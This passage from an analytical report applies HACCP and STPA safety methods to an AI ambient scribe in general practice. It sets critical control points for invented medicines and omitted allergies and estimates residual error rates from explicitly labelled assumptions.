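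**CCP 2 covers allergies.** The doctor enters a new allergy, or chooses "asked, none new" or "not discussed", before seeing the draft's allergy entry. The model lists any allergies it finds in the transcript. Separately, code searches for words such as "allergic" and "reaction" and plays the matching passages. If the doctor's entry and the model's list conflict, the application will not file the note until the doctor resolves the conflict. The model may never write "no known allergies" itself.

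| | CCP 1: medicines | CCP 2: allergies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Critical limit | Every medicine in the note passed both comparisons or was typed by the doctor | Every note has an allergy status from the doctor that agrees with its text |
| Monitoring | Code checks every note at approval | Code checks every note at approval |
| Immediate corrective action | Hold the note and ask the doctor to correct it | Hold the note and ask the doctor to correct it |
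| If the check itself fails | Stop filing, repair the check, and recheck every note since the last passed test | The same, and contact patients whose allergy is missing |
| Verification | Daily test with planted medicines, monthly expert review | Daily test with planted allergies, monthly expert review |
| Records | Both comparisons, the doctor's entry, and all software versions | The entry, the passages played, and any disagreement |

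At 10,000 notes a month, a failed weekly test would leave about 2,300 notes to recheck, and a failed daily test about 330. The company can correct mistakes more easily than the pharmacy could, because each note belongs to a known patient. But an error may already have reached a hospital in a referral letter.

NHS guidance requires the doctor's approval, but this plan does not treat it as a CCP. This is because software can record that a doctor clicked "approve", but not whether the doctor read the note. The company could query any approval that takes less than 15 seconds (A). That would catch the worst cases, but not a doctor who leaves a note open without reading it.

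### An invented medicine, followed to a residual rate

The company decides that at most 1 approved note in 1,000 may contain an invented medicine (A), or 10 a month.

It assumes that 2% of drafts contain one before any check (A). This is a rough guess from the census, which found 47 allergy and medicine errors in 565 notes (about 8 per 100), and roughly a fifth of the findings came from the search for fabrications. It also assumes that the model introduces the error in 120 of the 200 faulty drafts a month, and speech recognition in the other 80 (A).

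| Stage | From the model | From speech recognition | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Draft | 120 (A) | 80 (A) | 200 |
| After comparison with the transcript | 6, as the check misses 5% (A) | 80, as it misses all of them | 86 |
| After comparison with the record | 6, assuming no further help (A) | 8, as 10% match by chance (A) | 14 |
| After the doctor's review, which misses 70% (A) | 4 | 6 | 10 |

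The 70% comes from the experiment described earlier, in which physicians reviewed messages containing planted errors. The third row assumes no further help with the model's errors because the model also reads the record and may copy an old medicine from it. The table also assumes that doctors always type the right name when the application asks (A).

The second comparison is the most useful step. Without it, 86 faulty notes would reach the doctor and about 60 would enter patients' records. A company that had tested its transcript check only on the model's errors would have expected 7 to enter the records (200 × 5% × 70%).

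The drawback is needless interruptions. If 15% of notes mention a genuine medicine that is not in the record, such as ibuprofen from a supermarket (A), the application will interrupt doctors needlessly about 1,500 times a month to catch 186 errors. At 15 seconds each (A), these interruptions take about six hours a month across all the practices. That seems worthwhile, but it may not feel that way to a doctor who is running late.

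### An omitted allergy, followed to a residual rate

This calculation covers only allergies that are new to the record, because one already recorded stays on the patient's list even if the note leaves it out. The company again accepts 1 faulty note in 1,000 (A).

Suppose 2% of patients, or 200 a month, report a new allergy (A), and the model's list omits 20% of these allergies (A), or 40 a month. Speech recognition garbles the words in 16 of those cases, and the model omits them in the other 24 (A).

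For the 16 garbled cases, the word search finds nothing and the application relies on the doctor's memory. If doctors forget half (A), 8 allergies are lost. For the other 24, the search finds 90% (A), and doctors who hear the passage still enter it wrongly 5% of the time (A). They forget half of those it doesn't find. The number lost is

24 × (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 2.3,

which brings the total to about 10 a month.

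Suppose the company used a general omission check instead of CCP 2. The better method that Fox and colleagues tested missed 63% of flawed notes, so it would miss about 25 of the 40 here. A doctor who misses 70% of flawed notes would then approve about 18 of those 25. The check would also flag roughly 600 notes that had nothing missing.

Ten lost allergies in 10,000 notes roughly meets the company's limit. But only 200 patients reported a new allergy, so the tool loses the allergy for one in 20 of the patients this control is meant to protect. A limit per reported allergy would be less misleading, and the current plan would not meet a strict one.

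About nine of the ten losses depend on the assumption that doctors forget half of what the software fails to find. No study cited here measured that fraction, so the company should measure it before anything else.

### Validation, verification and records

To validate the control, the company has to test each part separately, on cases where it knows the right answer. If it instead repeated the pharmacy's test, looking for invented medicines in 2,995 approved notes, the tool would have an 80% chance of passing only if the true rate of invented medicines were about 1 in 13,000, far below the company's limit.

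Existing notes are a poor source of correct answers. Fox and colleagues audited 98 notes that clinicians wrote for public research collections, and every one differed materially from its transcript. Planting omissions in existing notes is also difficult. Only 71 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact succeeded. The others failed mostly because the fact also appeared elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally.

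A better method is to record actors following scripts that each mention a new allergy. If the tool loses none of the allergies in 299 such consultations, its loss rate is below 1% with 95% confidence, at least for people who speak like the actors. With its calculated loss rate of 5%, the tool would almost certainly fail this test. The scripts should include mumbling, regional accents, medicines with similar names, and patients who say "penicillin doesn't agree with me" instead of "I'm allergic".

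For monthly verification, the company could ask practices to search for allergies added to a record within a few weeks of a note that doesn't mention them. Some of those patients will also have told the doctor at the consultation the note covers. This search is a more efficient way to find missing allergies than a random sample, in which 1,000 notes would contain only about 20 new allergies.

Reviewers also need the recordings, because the note and the transcript can both be wrong about what the patient said. But keeping recordings creates a privacy risk. One compromise is to delete most of them after 30 days (A), keep a small random sample for longer, and inform patients.

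### What the plan adds to the DCB0129 hazard log

A competent manufacturer would already have both hazards in its log. *Use and adoption of AI ambient scribes in general practice* explains that the practice's own log, under DCB0160, lists each hazard with its possible clinical effects, its controls and a final assessment of risk. For the omitted allergy, the two documents might look like this:

| Question | Hazard log entry | HACCP plan |
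| --- | --- | --- |
| What controls the hazard? | "Clinician reviews note. Users receive training." | The doctor enters an allergy status, and code compares it with the model's list |
| When has the control failed? | Not stated | When a note lacks a status or contradicts it |
| Who would know, and how soon? | Staff, through incident reports | Code, before filing the note |
| What happens then? | "Investigate and update the log" | The application holds the note, and a failed test triggers a recheck of up to a day's notes |
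| How much risk remains? | "Very low" | About 10 in 10,000 notes, or 5% of new allergies |

The log entry is invented, and a careful safety officer could write a better one. DCB0160 also calls for a monitoring framework, which could contain everything in the right-hand column. But HACCP requires a limit and a planned response for every CCP, so a vague entry is visibly incomplete.

The last row matters because the tool could lose nine times as many allergies without any change to its rating on the likelihood scale that Asgari and colleagues adapted from medical device standards. The scale's lowest category, "very low", covers errors in fewer than 1% of notes, which would include both 10 lost allergies a month and 90.

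HACCP's definition of a significant hazard also requires the team to judge the hazard without any controls, which shows how much the team is relying on the doctor's review. Teams using NHS England's template may start from different points. Safehand's *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 6* (2025) reports that people interpret the template's "Initial Clinical Risk" and "Existing Controls" columns in many different ways. One team might count the doctor's review as an existing control and rate the initial risk as low, while another rates the same tool without counting the review.

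The hazard log is broader than the HACCP plan, though, because it also covers delayed notes and system failures, which can hurt patients but are not hazards in the product itself. The company needs both documents, and the HACCP plan can supply the detail for the few hazards that have a CCP.

### Omissions that leave no trace

CCP 2 works because the team knew in advance that allergies matter. It does not help when a patient mentions in passing that they have stopped taking their tablets, or that their father died at 45. The company could add more compulsory fields, but twenty of them would bring back the form-filling that the scribe was supposed to replace.

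In the experiment with planted errors, physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, so doctors may not be especially bad at noticing omissions. However, those physicians were reviewing drafted messages, while a doctor reviewing a consultation note has to remember a conversation. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) argues that doctors may miss absent information more than visible mistakes, but it didn't test this.

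An STPA team would concentrate on that memory. The doctor controls what enters the record, but after the consultation only the recording can provide feedback on the doctor's memory of what the patient said. The team would ask who else knows what was said and, since the patient does, might require the doctor to read the medicines and allergies aloud before the patient leaves. A HACCP team could also think of this, but its method directs attention to the note, and the patient appears only at the start of the flow diagram.

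### Approval as a routine

In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, clinicians considered their scribe safe as long as someone examined each note before submitting it. That condition gets harder to meet as the tool improves. After CCP 1, only 14 drafts in 10,000 still contain an invented medicine. A doctor who approves 25 notes a day (A) would receive one about every six weeks and, if they miss 70% of them, notice one every four or five months. A doctor who finds these errors so rarely is unlikely to keep reading closely.

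This hardly matters for medicines. If routine raised doctors' miss rate to 95% (A), 13 faulty notes a month would get through instead of 10, because the code already catches most of the medicine errors. It matters much more for weakened warnings, where the doctor's review is the only control.

In STPA, approval is a control action that is unsafe when the note is wrong, and the analyst then looks for reasons a competent doctor would approve the note anyway. Here, months of good drafts have probably taught the doctor that the tool is reliable, and more training is unlikely to outweigh that experience. The team might instead require the application to show the urgent advice separately, beside the doctor's own recorded words, so that the doctor has something specific to compare.

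### The hurried clinic

NHS England tells NHS organisations to deploy these tools "at pace". It cites a study in which appointments became 8.2% shorter and emergency departments saw 13.4% more patients per shift. Both are benefits if the care was as good. But doctors could use the time a scribe saves to check the note, so a manager who fills that time with more patients removes part of a safety control, even though the software hasn't changed.

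Suppose doctors in a hurried clinic forget 80% of the allergies that the software fails to find (A), instead of half, and enter 15% of the others wrongly (A), instead of 5%. The number of allergies lost rises from 10 a month to 18, about as many as with the general omission check. Yet the monitoring log would show no deviation, because the critical limit shows only that the doctor made an entry, not that the entry is true. Every note would still have an allergy status that agreed with its text, since a wrong "not discussed" agrees with a note that leaves the allergy out.

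An STPA would include the practice manager as a controller, and setting appointment length would be one of the manager's control actions. The manager mostly gets feedback on waiting times and the number of patients seen, which doesn't show whether checking has got worse. The STPA team could require a monthly report on how long after each consultation doctors approve their notes, and a rule for lengthening appointments if the delay grows. This would also give a HACCP team a reason to repeat its hazard analysis, since changes in working conditions change the process.

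The practice can also use the finding to tighten the limit at CCP 2, so that the doctor must enter the allergy status before the next recording can start. If this cut forgetting to 10% (A), with the other assumptions as before, about 3 allergies a month would be lost instead of 10. A doctor who is running late will be tempted to choose "not discussed" for everyone, so the practice should also track how often each doctor chooses it.
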